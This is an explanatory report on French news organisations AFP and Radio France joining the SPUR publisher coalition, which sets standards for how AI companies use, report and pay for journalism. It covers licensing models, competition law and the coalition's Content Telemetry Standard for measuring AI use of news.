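# AFP and Radio France in the SPUR coalition: French media and the licensing of news to AI companies

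## What AFP and Radio France joined in October 2026

Agence France-Presse (AFP) is France's international news agency, which sells text, photos and video mainly to other media. Radio France is France's public radio broadcaster. In October 2026 both joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), a non-profit group of publishers that writes common standards for how AI companies use journalism, report that use and pay for it. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched SPUR in February 2026.

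By joining SPUR, AFP and Radio France gained a part in writing its rules on AI use of news. Joining did not put their content on sale, because members still make their own deals with AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). AFP already has one with the French AI developer Mistral. The value of helping to write the rules depends on whether AI companies adopt them and on how far French and European law obliges those companies to pay for news.

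### How an AI assistant uses a news report

Suppose an agency reporter files the result of a mayoral election at nine in the evening. Within minutes, a regional newspaper that subscribes to the agency publishes the dispatch on its website. At ten, someone who might once have opened that website asks an AI assistant who won.

The training of the model behind the assistant cannot have covered who won tonight's run-off, because it ended months before the vote. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters on large amounts of data before users put questions to it. That data may well have included older agency dispatches. The model has learned from such text what a run-off is and how people usually report one.

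So the assistant searches the web, finds the newspaper's page and adds the text to the model's input, a step called grounding. Grounding doesn't change the model's parameters, so if another user asks the same question a minute later, the assistant generally has to fetch the article again or reuse a stored copy. A user who has read the winner's name and the margin in the answer has little reason to click the link below it, if there is one.

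A licence is permission from a rights holder to use content on agreed terms, usually for payment. It can cover training, grounding or both. The difference matters commercially because a large archive is useful for training even when it is old, whereas an hour-old election result is valuable for grounding because it is recent. The New York Times' agreement with Amazon, announced in May 2025, covers both. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, wrote that it allows Amazon to display summaries and short excerpts in real time, in products such as the voice assistant Alexa, and to train its models on the newspaper's content.

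Many AI companies have used journalism without any such agreement. The SPUR Coalition complains that journalism goes into training, fine-tuning (a further, narrower round of training) and grounding "without common standards for permission or payment". AI companies dispute that they always need permission. In the United States, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in one case, Stanciuc reported, and argued that training on publishers' work can be fair use, an exception in American copyright law. That argument concerns training in the United States and does not settle whether an AI assistant in France needs permission to retrieve the day's news.

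In the example, the answer may also leave out the agency whose reporter was in the town hall, a problem specific to news agencies. The assistant found the report on the newspaper's site, so any link or credit is likely to go to the newspaper. The newspaper has paid the agency for the dispatch, but the AI company has paid neither unless it has a contract with one of them.

### Radio France's announcement

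Radio France announced on Thursday 8 October, before AFP, that it was joining SPUR. It described the coalition's purpose as a "responsible and transparent" framework for AI's use of media content. According to Satellifacts' *Radio France : mobilisation autour des enjeux de l'IA* (2026), the group presented the decision as part of an approach it had already begun. The announcement also included an opt-out from Google's AI summaries, the answers that Google's search engine writes above or in place of its usual links. An opt-out is a statement or technical setting that a rights holder uses to withhold content from a use that would otherwise be allowed.

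Google introduced those summaries, called AI Overviews, in France at the end of July 2026. On 11 August, Apig, a federation that represents nearly 300 French newspapers, said it had complained to the national competition authority. Euronews' *Google AI summaries French daily newspapers file complaint with competition authority* (2026) reported that the federation wanted the authority to hold Google to its 2022 commitments on paying French news publishers. Radio France acted about ten weeks after the launch, when the French media sector was already in open dispute with Google. Its opt-out is compatible with joining SPUR, because it withholds content from one product on present terms, and SPUR's members can work on terms under which a publisher might supply that content.

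The French state owns Radio France, and public money provides most of its income. Until 2022 that money came largely from a licence fee on households with a television. Parliament then abolished the fee and gave public broadcasting a share of value-added tax instead. Advertising and other commercial activities bring in much less. The group's national stations include France Inter (general interest), franceinfo (rolling news), France Culture and France Musique, and its local network is called ici (France Bleu until 2025). Online it offers live streams, podcasts and written news. The written news is the easiest part of its output for an AI assistant to retrieve and summarise.

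Radio France is unusual among those seeking payment from AI companies because taxes fund its reporting. When a newspaper loses a reader to an AI answer, it loses subscription or advertising income, whereas Radio France mostly loses contact with a listener whose taxes have already paid for the report. Other public broadcasters in SPUR are in a similar position, including the BBC, which helped found the coalition, and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada, which joined in June.

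### AFP's announcement and its reasons

SPUR announced its autumn intake of more than 40 members a few days later. Press accounts date the announcement to either 12 or 13 October, probably because of time zones. Tobitt's article went online at one minute past midnight on 13 October in London, when it was still the evening of 12 October in New York. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from New York, uses 12 October, while AFP's dispatch uses 13 October.

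The new members included The New York Times, The Atlantic, The Economist, the British broadcaster ITV News, and publishers' associations from Japan, Brazil and Argentina. AFP's dispatch, which Noovo Info published as *De nombreux médias s’allient pour former une coalition face à l’IA* (2026), also listed Radio France among the roughly 40 new members, so Radio France's announcement of 8 October and SPUR's announcement the following week refer to the same group.

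In its own statement, under a headline about the media writing "the rules of the game", AFP (2026) said it intended to speak for news agencies within the coalition. Its chief executive, Fabrice Fries, said that AI assistants answer the questions of millions of people every day with information that agency journalists were often the first to gather and check. "This value at the source must be recognised, cited and paid for," he said (translated from French).

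Being cited and being paid are separate demands, and a news agency has particular reason to make both. A newspaper wants to be cited partly because a link may bring readers. AFP earns its money mainly from syndication, in which clients republish its work, so a reader's click is worth much less to it directly. But a citation also records where information came from, and without that record an agency has difficulty showing an AI company that the company used its work. AFP made the same connection in its statement, calling an objective account of these uses the precondition for any negotiation. SPUR had launched its first standard that month, a method for AI systems to report to publishers how they use the publishers' content.

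Fries's argument does need that kind of evidence. The claim that agency journalists "often" gathered the information first is plausible to anyone who has compared the foreign pages of several newspapers, but Fries gave no figure for it. Some of the coverage of the announcement also came from SPUR members. AFP reported on its own membership, and Press Gazette, the British trade publication for which Tobitt writes, joined at the same time as an associate member. These ties give no reason to doubt who joined, but they are a reason to treat statements about how much AI companies owe to journalism as one side's opening position.

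Much of the news coverage cited a fall in visits from Google searches. These visits fell 33% across more than 2,500 websites worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published and the Straits Times report cited. The fall explains why publishers, who point to AI answers as a cause, are worried, but the figure does not measure a loss to AFP or Radio France. It also does not separate the effect of AI answers from other changes in search, and the period it covers ended eight months before AI Overviews reached France.

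AFP's legal form helps explain its interest in revenue from AI companies. A 1957 law established it as an autonomous body that operates commercially but has no share capital or shareholders. Newspaper publishers, public broadcasters, the state and the agency's staff have representatives on its board. The law also forbids any ideological, political or economic group from taking control of it. AFP cannot raise money by issuing shares, so it depends heavily on sales and payments from the state.

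AFP sells text, photographs, graphics, recorded and live video, archives and fact-checks, and it offers an automated feed from which clients' software can collect material. Its traditional customers are newspapers, broadcasters and websites, but it also sells to companies and public institutions. French ministries and other public bodies subscribe to the service, and the government also compensates AFP for the cost of its general-interest missions, such as maintaining a worldwide network of reporters. The state's contribution is substantial, but trouble among AFP's clients can still affect the agency, because newspapers that lose readers to AI answers have less to spend on it.

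The Associated Press, AFP's American counterpart, joined SPUR in June as a founding member, the same rank as the organisations that started the coalition. InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member* quoted the agency's chief executive, Daisy Veerasingham, who stressed collaboration and innovation, whereas Fries later stressed payment. The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA), which represents 33 agencies, became an affiliate at the end of August. Its members get a discount if they join SPUR individually, according to EANA's *European Alliance of News Agencies Joins the SPUR Coalition as Affiliate Member* (2026).

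The Associated Press, the other global agency, also has a seat on SPUR's board. Owen (2026), in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, quoted a list of the board's members in November that included the Associated Press but not AFP. AFP can still contribute to the standards, but on that evidence it has no seat on the board.

### The French members and the size of the coalition

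French publishers had entered SPUR four months before AFP. On 3 June, at the congress of the world association of news publishers in Marseille, the coalition announced 30 new members. They included CMA Media, which is the media arm of the shipping company CMA CGM and owns BFM, RMC and Brut, and SIPA Ouest-France, which publishes the regional daily *Ouest-France*. CMA Media took a seat on the board, and Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, welcomed it as SPUR's first French founding member. CB News' *Une coalition mondiale de médias s'élargit pour parler d'une voix* reported that Jean-Christophe Tortora of CMA Media used the occasion to call for a "New Deal" between publishers, platforms and public authorities. Tortora also asked President Macron to take the publishers' appeal to the G7 summit at Evian that month. The board list that Owen quoted in November omits CMA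 Media, though the list may simply be incomplete.

The October intake widened the French group. Besides AFP and Radio France, it included the sports daily *L'Équipe* and locales.tv, a grouping of local television channels, both named in Satellifacts' *SPUR : l'AFP, "L'Equipe" et locales.tv parmi les nouveaux membres* (2026). *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) adds the financial news title *Zone Bourse*. These organisations have little in common commercially. A financial site may hope to sell fresh market news to an AI company at a good price, while a state-owned radio group may care more about whether an assistant credits its reporting. They can more easily agree that they want to know what AI systems take from them.

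SPUR members still set their own strategies. *Le Monde* has a partnership with OpenAI, and AFP kept its agreement with Mistral when it joined SPUR. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, licenses its work to Amazon and now belongs to the coalition too. In its *Frequently asked questions*, SPUR says media owners may license their work "if they choose".

SPUR puts its total membership after October at more than 80, in over 20 countries. The coalition had six founding members before the Marseille congress (five British organisations and the Belgian group Mediahuis). Adding the 30 newcomers in AOP's *The SPUR Coalition welcomes 30 new members* (2026) and another 40 in October gives 76. This sum is lower because it rounds "more than 40" down to 40 and omits members who joined between the two announcements, including the Associated Press and the European news agencies' alliance. SPUR's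 figure is therefore the better one, though those two members alone do not account for the whole difference.

Either number is a rough guide to how much journalism the coalition covers, because SPUR counts an association as one member. The Independent Community News Network, a British body that joined in October, has 120 small publishers as members. Granger took its joining to mean that those publishers are now represented in discussions with AI companies. This is looser than membership, since a small publisher can belong to the network without having decided anything about SPUR. Similarly, AFP joined as a single organisation, but many publishers that have not joined carry its dispatches on their sites.

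## What SPUR does, and why it is not collective licensing

SPUR began with an open letter from the heads of its five British founders. Tim Davie of the BBC, Jon Slade of the Financial Times, Anna Bateson of the Guardian, David Rhodes of Sky News and Anna Jones of Telegraph Media Group invited media leaders around the world to join them. In the letter, reproduced in InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition*, they promised to develop shared technical standards, reduce "friction" in licensing and look for gaps in the tools that protect publishers' content. They also wanted to work with policymakers on regulation, but they did not offer to sell anyone's journalism.

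Since then, much of SPUR's work has gone into the Content Telemetry Standard, its method for reporting AI use. Members also receive briefings and can join technical working groups, according to a Q&A that the Swiss publisher Ringier (2026) published when it joined. Some members are testing their websites' defences against scrapers, programs that copy pages automatically. SPUR plans to publish a version of the results, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*

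### Founders, fees and board seats

Founding members of SPUR pay higher fees than other members and sit on the board, as Tobitt (2026) explained in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*. Publishers can still gain this status after the launch. Mediahuis was the first from outside Britain to do so. CMA Media and the Associated Press followed in June, and DMGT, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, joined the board in November, according to Owen.

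Other organisations that produce original journalism can apply to become standard members. Trade bodies become affiliates, as the European Publishers Council did in June. SPUR offers associate membership for a nominal fee to small organisations and to those that want to show support without a full commitment.

AFP and Radio France are probably standard members. Neither is a trade body, and neither appears on the list of board members from November. Associate membership is harder to rule out for Radio France, because New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ chose it. But CBC/Radio-Canada, a large public broadcaster like Radio France, was among the standard members that SPUR announced in June. AFP wants to speak for news agencies within the coalition, which would be odd if it were avoiding a full commitment.

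SPUR's initial founders had paid all of its costs up to June, when the coalition said that membership fees would provide additional money in future. The publishers that financed the early work therefore also direct it. The Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* reported that, after a public consultation on the telemetry standard closed in July, the coalition told members it was still completing the legal framework for an industry-owned non-profit organisation. It also reported SPUR's discussions with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Those discussions did not commit the AI companies to adopting anything.

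### Four ways for publishers to act together

The SPUR Coalition states that it "is not a collective licensing organisation". If an AI company wants to use articles from 300 French newspapers in its answers, for example, the publishers can cooperate in several ways that look alike from outside but differ in who grants permission and who agrees the price.

If the newspapers belong only to a standards body such as SPUR, the company still needs 300 contracts. The standards body can make those contracts easier to write and check, for example by defining what counts as one use of an article. It holds none of the newspapers' rights, so it cannot license their articles to the company and has no licence money to divide among the newspapers.

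The newspapers could instead negotiate a framework agreement together. One team settles the general terms, such as the payment formula, with the AI company. Each newspaper then decides whether to sign its own contract on those terms. The company still deals with 300 sellers, but it negotiates the main terms only once.

Unlike SPUR, a collective management organisation grants the licence itself. The newspapers authorise the organisation to act for them, the AI company signs one contract and pays one bill, and the organisation distributes the money. EU Directive 2014/26 defines such a body as one whose sole or main purpose is to manage copyright or related rights for more than one rights holder, for their collective benefit. Its members must own or control it, or it must be non-profit. SPUR is non-profit, but it falls outside the definition because it does not manage anyone's rights.

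The directive gives rights holders some protection against the organisation that acts for them. They can withdraw their rights with no more than six months' notice, and the organisation generally has nine months from the end of the financial year to pay out what it has collected. It must also publish an annual transparency report. Radio France knows this system as a customer, since it pays the French music society Sacem for the songs its stations broadcast.

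If 40 of the 300 newspapers never authorised the organisation, an ordinary collective licence would not cover them, but an extended one would, because the law applies the organisation's agreement to rights holders who did not join. Article 12 of EU Directive 2019/790 allows member states to introduce extended licences for use on their own territory, but only in well-defined areas where obtaining individual permissions is so onerous that a deal is unlikely. The organisation must also represent enough of the rights holders concerned, treat those who did not join equally and let them withdraw their works easily at any time.

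In France, for example, the press federation Apig reached a framework agreement with Google in January 2021 over the neighbouring right, which lets press publishers and news agencies demand payment for online reuse. The agreement set criteria for calculating payments, including a newspaper's contribution to political and general news, the amount it published each day and its monthly online audience. Google then had to sign a separate licence with each newspaper. After the French competition authority fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for failing to negotiate with publishers in good faith, Apig and Google made a new agreement in March 2022.

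Apig's members are newspapers, so neither AFP nor Radio France belongs to it. But AFP worked alongside the federation in 2019, when AFP, Apig and the magazine publishers' union all complained to the competition authority about Google. AFP then signed its own agreement with Google in November 2021.

The French press has a collective management body in the strict sense, the Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP), which manages publishers' neighbouring rights. Unions of magazine, specialist and independent online publishers set it up in October 2021 with help from Sacem, which had collected music royalties for decades. DVP negotiates for the publishers that have given it a mandate, and it reached an agreement with Google in 2023. AFP has a separate contract with Google, which suggests that it did not rely on DVP in those dealings. It is unclear whether Radio France has given DVP a mandate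 for any of its rights.

Norway has an extended licence that predates the EU directive. The National Library puts twentieth-century Norwegian books online for readers in the country under an agreement with Kopinor, a collective management organisation. The agreement also covers authors and publishers who never joined Kopinor, though they can have their books removed. If France introduced a similar licence for the use of news by AI systems, it would cover AFP and Radio France without their having to join anything, unless they withdrew.

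In Denmark, collective management covers almost all of the country's news publishers, which are represented by the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO), founded in 2021. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, described it as the only such body in Europe to include both private publishers and the public broadcaster. A French equivalent would negotiate on behalf of Radio France, *Le Monde* and the regional press together. DPCMO first licensed news to search engines and social media, and after the launch of ChatGPT its members extended its mandate to generative AI.

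RSL Collective, an American non-profit launched in September 2025, is attempting something similar worldwide. It plans to sell AI companies a blanket licence, which would cover all its members' content at a single price. Publishers could withdraw particular content or opt out of a licence with a particular AI company. When the Reuters Institute wrote about RSL Collective, the licensing plan was not yet active, and co-founder Doug Leeds put its membership at about 1,500 media organisations.

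The Guardian and the Associated Press are on Leeds's list and are also founding members of SPUR, so publishers can evidently belong to both kinds of organisation. Yet Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told the Marseille congress in June that SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing, "which frankly will minimise the outcome". He may have been thinking of the single price. A blanket licence might pay a newspaper less than the good deal it could get alone, though this risk is very small for newspapers that no AI company has contacted.

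### The case for joining, and its weak points

The argument for SPUR starts from the claim that an AI company can do without any one publisher. Suppose five newspapers report the same election result, and an AI company would pay up to €100 to use it. If one newspaper refuses permission, the company can use the other four, so a newspaper acting alone can demand almost nothing. If all five refuse, the company cannot give its users the result, so together the newspapers could ask for as much as €100.

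Existing deals provide some evidence for this claim. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who now advises Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Tobitt counted around 20 deals between OpenAI and publishers. That is very few compared with the number of newspapers in the world, which suggests that OpenAI does not think it needs most of them. The claim is weaker for exclusive material such as an investigation, which no rival can supply on the day it is published. Even then the advantage may not last, because copyright protects the wording of an article but leaves other newspapers free to report the facts.

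Another argument for shared standards is that they would make deals cheaper to negotiate. An AI company that wants to license 300 newspapers has to agree with each of them on what it will count and the format of its reports. Most newspapers are too small to justify the lawyers' time. Shared standards would settle many of these points in advance. The European Publishers Council's *EPC joins the SPUR Coalition* adds that a market cannot work properly when sellers know too little about how buyers use their content.

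This is the most convincing part of the case, because AI companies would also save money. David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, told Digiday that several start-ups that sell licensing technology, including TollBit, have told the coalition they plan to build its standard into their products. But these start-ups are intermediaries, and the companies that run the AI models still need to adopt the standard.

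Supporters conclude from these two premises that unity will bring publishers better terms. Digiday summarised the reasoning as a belief that dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep" might succeed where even a famous newspaper would fail. But lowering the cost of making a deal mainly makes deals more likely. It does not give a buyer a reason to pay more for each article. In the election example, the price rises only because all five newspapers can refuse together, and a standards body does not give them that power.

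Denmark's publishers have come much closer to a united refusal, but their experience so far is discouraging. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the short extracts in search results, but it is still arguing with Google about the final price. It had no deal with most of the major generative AI companies when the Reuters Institute described its work. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google did not dispute having trained models on Danish news but would not pay for it. DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

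Denmark is a small market, and an AI company can serve most of its users without Danish news. A coalition that includes *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press would be much harder to ignore if its members withheld their work together. The Danish case still shows that near-complete unity in one country isn't enough when the buyer believes it can legally use the material anyway. France's market is larger, but its publishers are far less united.

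Members' separate deals further weaken the threat of refusal. Several of SPUR's founders, including the Guardian, already had AI contracts when someone at the Marseille congress asked McCabe about them. He answered that these companies could get deals and had created SPUR because they believed the future of journalism was at stake. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that SPUR is a club for publishers whom AI companies have turned down, but it doesn't solve the economic problem. Each contract gives an AI company another lawful source of news, so a refusal by everyone else would hurt it less.

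If AFP licenses the election result to an AI company, the five newspapers lose most of their leverage even if all of them refuse to license their own reports. Buttle, speaking in a personal capacity to the Reuters Institute, thought that AI systems supplied by news agencies under licence would meet much of the demand for straightforward reporting of events, and advised publishers to concentrate on analysis, opinion and other "inherently human content". AFP's contract with Mistral may therefore benefit AFP but weaken the bargaining position of some of its fellow members, who are also its customers.

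*Le Monde* has different doubts. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked at the same congress how SPUR could be useful to a newspaper that already had partnerships with several platforms and expected to sign more. He did not want to pay fees to sit "on the passenger seat", and feared that collective action would make the newspaper less agile. Common standards could even help such a publisher's competitors by making it easier for AI companies to buy from them. *Le Monde* would benefit mostly from having better information when its contracts come up for renewal.

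Small publishers have more to gain from standards, because they cannot afford to develop their own and rarely receive an offer, but they may still earn little. Reuters reported in 2021 that payments under Apig's first agreement with Google ranged from about $1.3 million for *Le Monde* to less than $14,000 for a local paper. SPUR's approach could produce similar differences, since Buttle wants usage to become the basic unit of value in the market, and AI systems will presumably use large national titles more often than local ones. A local newspaper might prefer a minimum payment for every member, which a collective management organisation could arrange but SPUR cannot.

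### What competition law allows

Publishers compete with one another, so the law limits how far they can act together. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between competitors that fix prices or other trading conditions, and French law contains a similar ban. If SPUR's members agreed on a minimum price for licensing an article, they would risk heavy fines. An agreement to block a particular AI company until it paid could also break the law, as a collective boycott.

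Technical standards are much safer under competition law. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally does not restrict competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can obtain the standard on fair terms. SPUR broadly fits this description. It held a public consultation on its first standard, invites journalism organisations from any country to join, and leaves members free to make other arrangements. Its refusal to negotiate prices is therefore legally prudent, as well as convenient for large members.

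The limit could become harder to respect as SPUR moves from measurement to the "responsible licensing frameworks" it also promises. A common definition of "use" does not set how much an AI company should pay, but a model contract with a recommended rate would come close to a joint price. The lockstep blocking that Digiday described would carry a similar risk if members coordinated it, though each publisher can decide on its own to block an AI company's crawler.

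Collective management organisations have more freedom to set common prices, although competition law applies to them too. In a 1989 case about the fees that Sacem charged French discotheques, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such a society serves a legitimate purpose, and that its contracts with users restrict competition only if they go beyond what is needed to protect its members' rights. French law also expressly permits publishers and news agencies to entrust their neighbouring right to a collective management organisation. French publishers can therefore lawfully bargain over price together through DVP or a similar body. SPUR avoids the obligations of that system by staying outside it, but gives up the ability to bargain over price collectively, which is the system's main advantage.

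De Zanche, a media consultant and former executive at the British newspaper group News UK, sees a benefit in this restraint. De Zanche told Digiday that publishers' earlier alliances in online advertising ended up as one sales channel among dozens, but that SPUR concentrates on permission: who may use journalism in AI systems and on what terms. This focus may help members stay united, since they don't have to agree on what an article is worth. But permission matters to an AI company only if publishers can enforce a refusal in court or with technical barriers.

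### Who should write the rules

*To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), published in the American magazine *Columbia Journalism Review* soon after the launch, welcomed SPUR but asked whether a global alliance would accept *The Washington Post*, which belongs to Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, or CBS News, whose parent company David Ellison controls. Both owners' families made much of their wealth in technology companies that now invest heavily in AI. The article argued that the viability of their news organisations also depended on alignment with the US government, and suggested that SPUR might have to distinguish between publishers on these grounds. A non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, whose newspaper the *Guardian* is a founder of SPUR, wrote the article.

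SPUR is open to organisations anywhere whose main activity is creating original journalism. Its admission rule does not mention ownership, so *The Washington Post* could join. An ownership test would be hard to apply fairly, and it would shrink a coalition that depends on its size. But without one, an owner with a large stake in AI could have a say in how AI companies report and pay for news. This conflict of interest would be most serious on the board, where a publisher can gain more influence by paying more.

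Independence from governments is also a concern for the French members, because the French state has a say in both AFP and Radio France and wants French AI companies such as Mistral to succeed. AFP's 1957 statute protects it from outside control better than many private publishers are protected, but the state still has an interest in what French AI companies pay for French news.

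## How SPUR proposes to measure the use of news by AI systems

On 2 October 2026, the week before Radio France announced that it was joining, SPUR released its first rules, version 1.0 of a Content Telemetry Standard for counting AI systems' use of news. Telemetry is the automatic sending of measurements from one system to another. Granger (2026) wrote in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* that news organisations had until then struggled to find out whether, when or how AI platforms used their work.

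Publishers mostly rely on their web server logs, which record requests for pages but not what happens afterwards. The media journalist Langer, who interviewed SPUR's co-founder David Buttle in July 2026, pointed out that the logs miss many uses because AI systems often work from stored copies. A company can fetch an article once and use it in a thousand answers, and the publisher's log will show a single visit.

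### The five events

The standard divides the use of an article into five events: retrieved, grounded, cited, presented and engaged. In the earlier example of a mayoral election, retrieval happens when the assistant obtains the newspaper's report. Langer wrote that the draft also counted taking the report from a stored copy as retrieval. Retrieval is the easiest event for a publisher to check, but only when the assistant fetches the page from the live site. The newspaper's server can then record the request, and so can a company such as Fastly that delivers the newspaper's web pages.

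Grounding follows if the system adds the retrieved report to the model's input. Many retrieved pages are never added, since an assistant may fetch ten and use three. This happens inside the AI company's systems, where the newspaper cannot see it. If a report influences an answer without being credited, only the grounding event shows that the assistant used it.

A citation occurs when the answer refers to the report, but descriptions differ on what counts. Digiday described a citation as an explicit credit or a link. OpenAttribution, an open standard whose five content events have the same names as those in SPUR's draft, defines it more broadly, and one of its sample citation records has the type "paraphrase". If uncredited paraphrases count, the number of citations measures how often answers visibly draw on the report. AFP wants AI companies to name it as well as pay it, so it needs a narrower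 count that includes only credits and measures how often users could learn where the information came from.

Presentation means the user sees the content, for instance as an excerpt or a card beside the answer. SPUR called this event "displayed" in its draft. Engagement covers what the user does next. In *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*, Tobitt (2026) listed clicking, copying, sharing and directing an AI agent to act. A newspaper can usually see a click in its statistics, because the reader arrives on its site, but it cannot see someone copy a sentence from the answer.

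None of the five events covers training, although SPUR's complaint about unlicensed use includes it. A retrieval record may show that a company's crawler copied an article, but not whether the copy went into a training set. A practical reason for the gap is that a model learns from an enormous amount of text at once, and nobody can easily trace a later answer back to one article. But AFP's archive is valuable mainly for training, so the agency will learn little from the standard about the use of some of its most saleable material. For that, it has to depend on its contracts or on the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act.

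SPUR published the draft on 12 June and took comments until 24 July, two weeks longer than first planned. The main change since then is that version 1.0 supports images, video and audio as well as text (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). Both new French members need the added formats, since AFP sells photographs and video and Radio France produces mostly sound. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, said the revisions also make the standard easier to combine with systems such as C2PA, which attaches a record of origin to a media file.

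### What a report contains and where it goes

Each event produces its own record. OpenAttribution's documentation indicates the format. The record includes the type of event, the time, the web address of the content and the role of the sender, which may be the AI agent, a content marketplace, a delivery network or the publisher's own server. A grounding record can also include whether the text came from a stored copy and how many tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) the system loaded, which is 4,200 in the sample record. A citation record can include the length of the excerpt and whether the source was the main one for the answer.

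Several parties may report the same retrieval. An identifier created at the time of retrieval lets the system receiving the reports match them and count the retrieval once. It also lets a publisher compare the AI company's report with its own. Web addresses are less helpful to a news agency, because the address of a dispatch on a newspaper's site points to the newspaper.

OpenAttribution offers four levels of detail, from the full text of the question and answer down to web addresses and token counts. At the lowest level, a publisher can learn that an assistant used its article about a hospital scandal, but not what the user asked or whether the answer got the facts right. A broadcaster worried about AI systems distorting its journalism would want more detail, but an AI company has good reason to refuse because it also has to protect its users.

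SPUR wrote a companion document setting out the conditions an AI company must meet to count as compliant. The June preview, *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, required a company to send a separate record of each event in real time to a destination the publisher had chosen. Reports from AI agents would pass through an intermediary service, which would show each publisher only the events that concern its own content.

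The preview let a company qualify at any level of reporting, so the label "compliant" alone would not show whether the company reported citations and clicks or stopped at an earlier stage. The publisher has to set the minimum level in its licence. The sample licence in the preview specifies reporting at the grounding level, with the least detail about users. The publisher can also post a file on its website that gives the address for reports, but only the licence obliges anyone to send them.

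### What the same figures would be worth

The standard sets no price. Springer said publishers could use the data as a starting point for licensing discussions. Abu-Fadel distinguished this from deciding what content is worth or calculating a payment automatically. Payments would still depend heavily on which event is charged for.

Suppose an AI company reports how its assistant used one newspaper article in one day. The figures in this example are invented. The assistant retrieved the article 1,000 times, used it for grounding 400 times and discarded it the other 600 times. It cited the article in 150 answers. Users saw the content 120 times and clicked through to the newspaper 6 times.

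| Basis for payment | Number of events | Payment at €0.01 per event | Price per event needed to earn €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 400 | €4.00 | €0.01 |
| Citation | 150 | €1.50 | about €0.027 |
| Click | 6 | €0.06 | about €0.67 |

At the same price per event, the newspaper earns 67 times as much from groundings as from clicks. The parties could agree on a higher price per click so that this article earned the same total on any basis, but the choice of basis would still affect how the money is divided between articles. The assistant might also use another article for grounding 400 times but cite it in only 30 answers, because it supplied background facts. At one cent per event, that article would earn the same €4.00 from groundings but only €0.30 from citations, a fifth of what the first article would earn from citations. Agency journalism probably resembles the second article more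 often than the first, so AFP should prefer payment per grounding.

Each basis also changes the AI company's incentives. If it pays per citation, it saves money by crediting fewer sources, which is the opposite of what AFP wants. If it pays per click, it has a reason to keep readers inside the answer. A charge per grounding follows the actual use of journalism more closely, although the company could reduce the bill by consulting fewer sources. The newspaper also has to rely on the company's count of the 400 groundings, whereas it can count most of the six clicks itself.

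### Whether measurement has to come before negotiation

AFP's claim that an objective account of how AI systems use news must come before any negotiation is wrong if taken literally. Buttle, who was heavily involved in the Financial Times' agreement with OpenAI, told Langer that such early deals were not built around usage data. *Le Monde* obtained guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta. AFP itself reached its agreement with Mistral before SPUR's standard existed.

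Under SPUR's design, publishers would also usually negotiate a licence before receiving usage data. An AI company has to send reports only once a publisher has made them a condition of a licence, so the publisher gets the data after signing and can use it when the contract comes up for renewal. The publisher would have the data before negotiating only if the AI company reported voluntarily or a law required it to disclose its uses beforehand.

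A weaker version of AFP's claim is much easier to defend, namely that a publisher without usage figures cannot tell whether a fixed fee is generous. If an AI company pays a hypothetical €50,000 a year, that is ten cents per use if it uses the publisher's articles for grounding 500,000 times, but one cent if it uses them five million times. The publisher has to guess how often its articles are used, while the company has the figure.

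But a publisher with excellent usage data and no enforceable right would still have little to bargain with. Buttle described *Le Monde*'s contract with OpenAI as "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side", meaning that OpenAI was paying a publisher that might otherwise have become a legal threat. If so, the fee depended more on the strength of that threat than on how often ChatGPT used the newspaper. Some publishers may also find that AI systems hardly use their work, and the AI companies will point this out.

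Usage data also has editorial value. Jon Slade of the Financial Times told Tobitt that it would help publishers understand where to direct their effort by showing them which work is useful to AI systems and their users. This benefit does not depend on payment, so it may appeal to Radio France.

### Whether publishers can trust the reports

An AI company that pays by use would supply the figures for its own bill. Langer found that SPUR's draft provided for independent confirmation of retrievals only. In the invented example, the company could report 300 groundings instead of 400 and save a quarter of its payment, and the newspaper could not detect this from its server logs. The draft included cryptographic signatures, which prove who sent a report but not that it is accurate or complete.

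Buttle did not dispute the problem. He told Langer that publishers should negotiate audit rights in their licences, and that intermediaries between publishers and AI companies could do the checking. He also compared AI licensing to online advertising, where fraud was rampant until verification became routine.

The comparison is encouraging, but advertisers had more leverage than news publishers do. As buyers, they could stop paying websites that refused to prove that people had seen their advertisements. In AI licensing, the seller wants the proof and the buyer holds the data. A newspaper that doubts the figures can only withhold its articles, and the Danish publishers have found that this does not necessarily make an AI company agree to a deal.

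SPUR's first technical committee, on "auditing and evidencing", was due to meet on 15 October to consider how publishers can assess what AI systems report. The technology company FuzeBox AI announced in a press release, *FuzeBox AI Named Founding Co-Author of SPUR Coalition Technical Committee* (2026), that SPUR had chosen the company to help write the committee's work, which will define how publishers can confirm the reports independently. Version 1.0 of the standard evidently left this question open, since the committee began work only after it was released.

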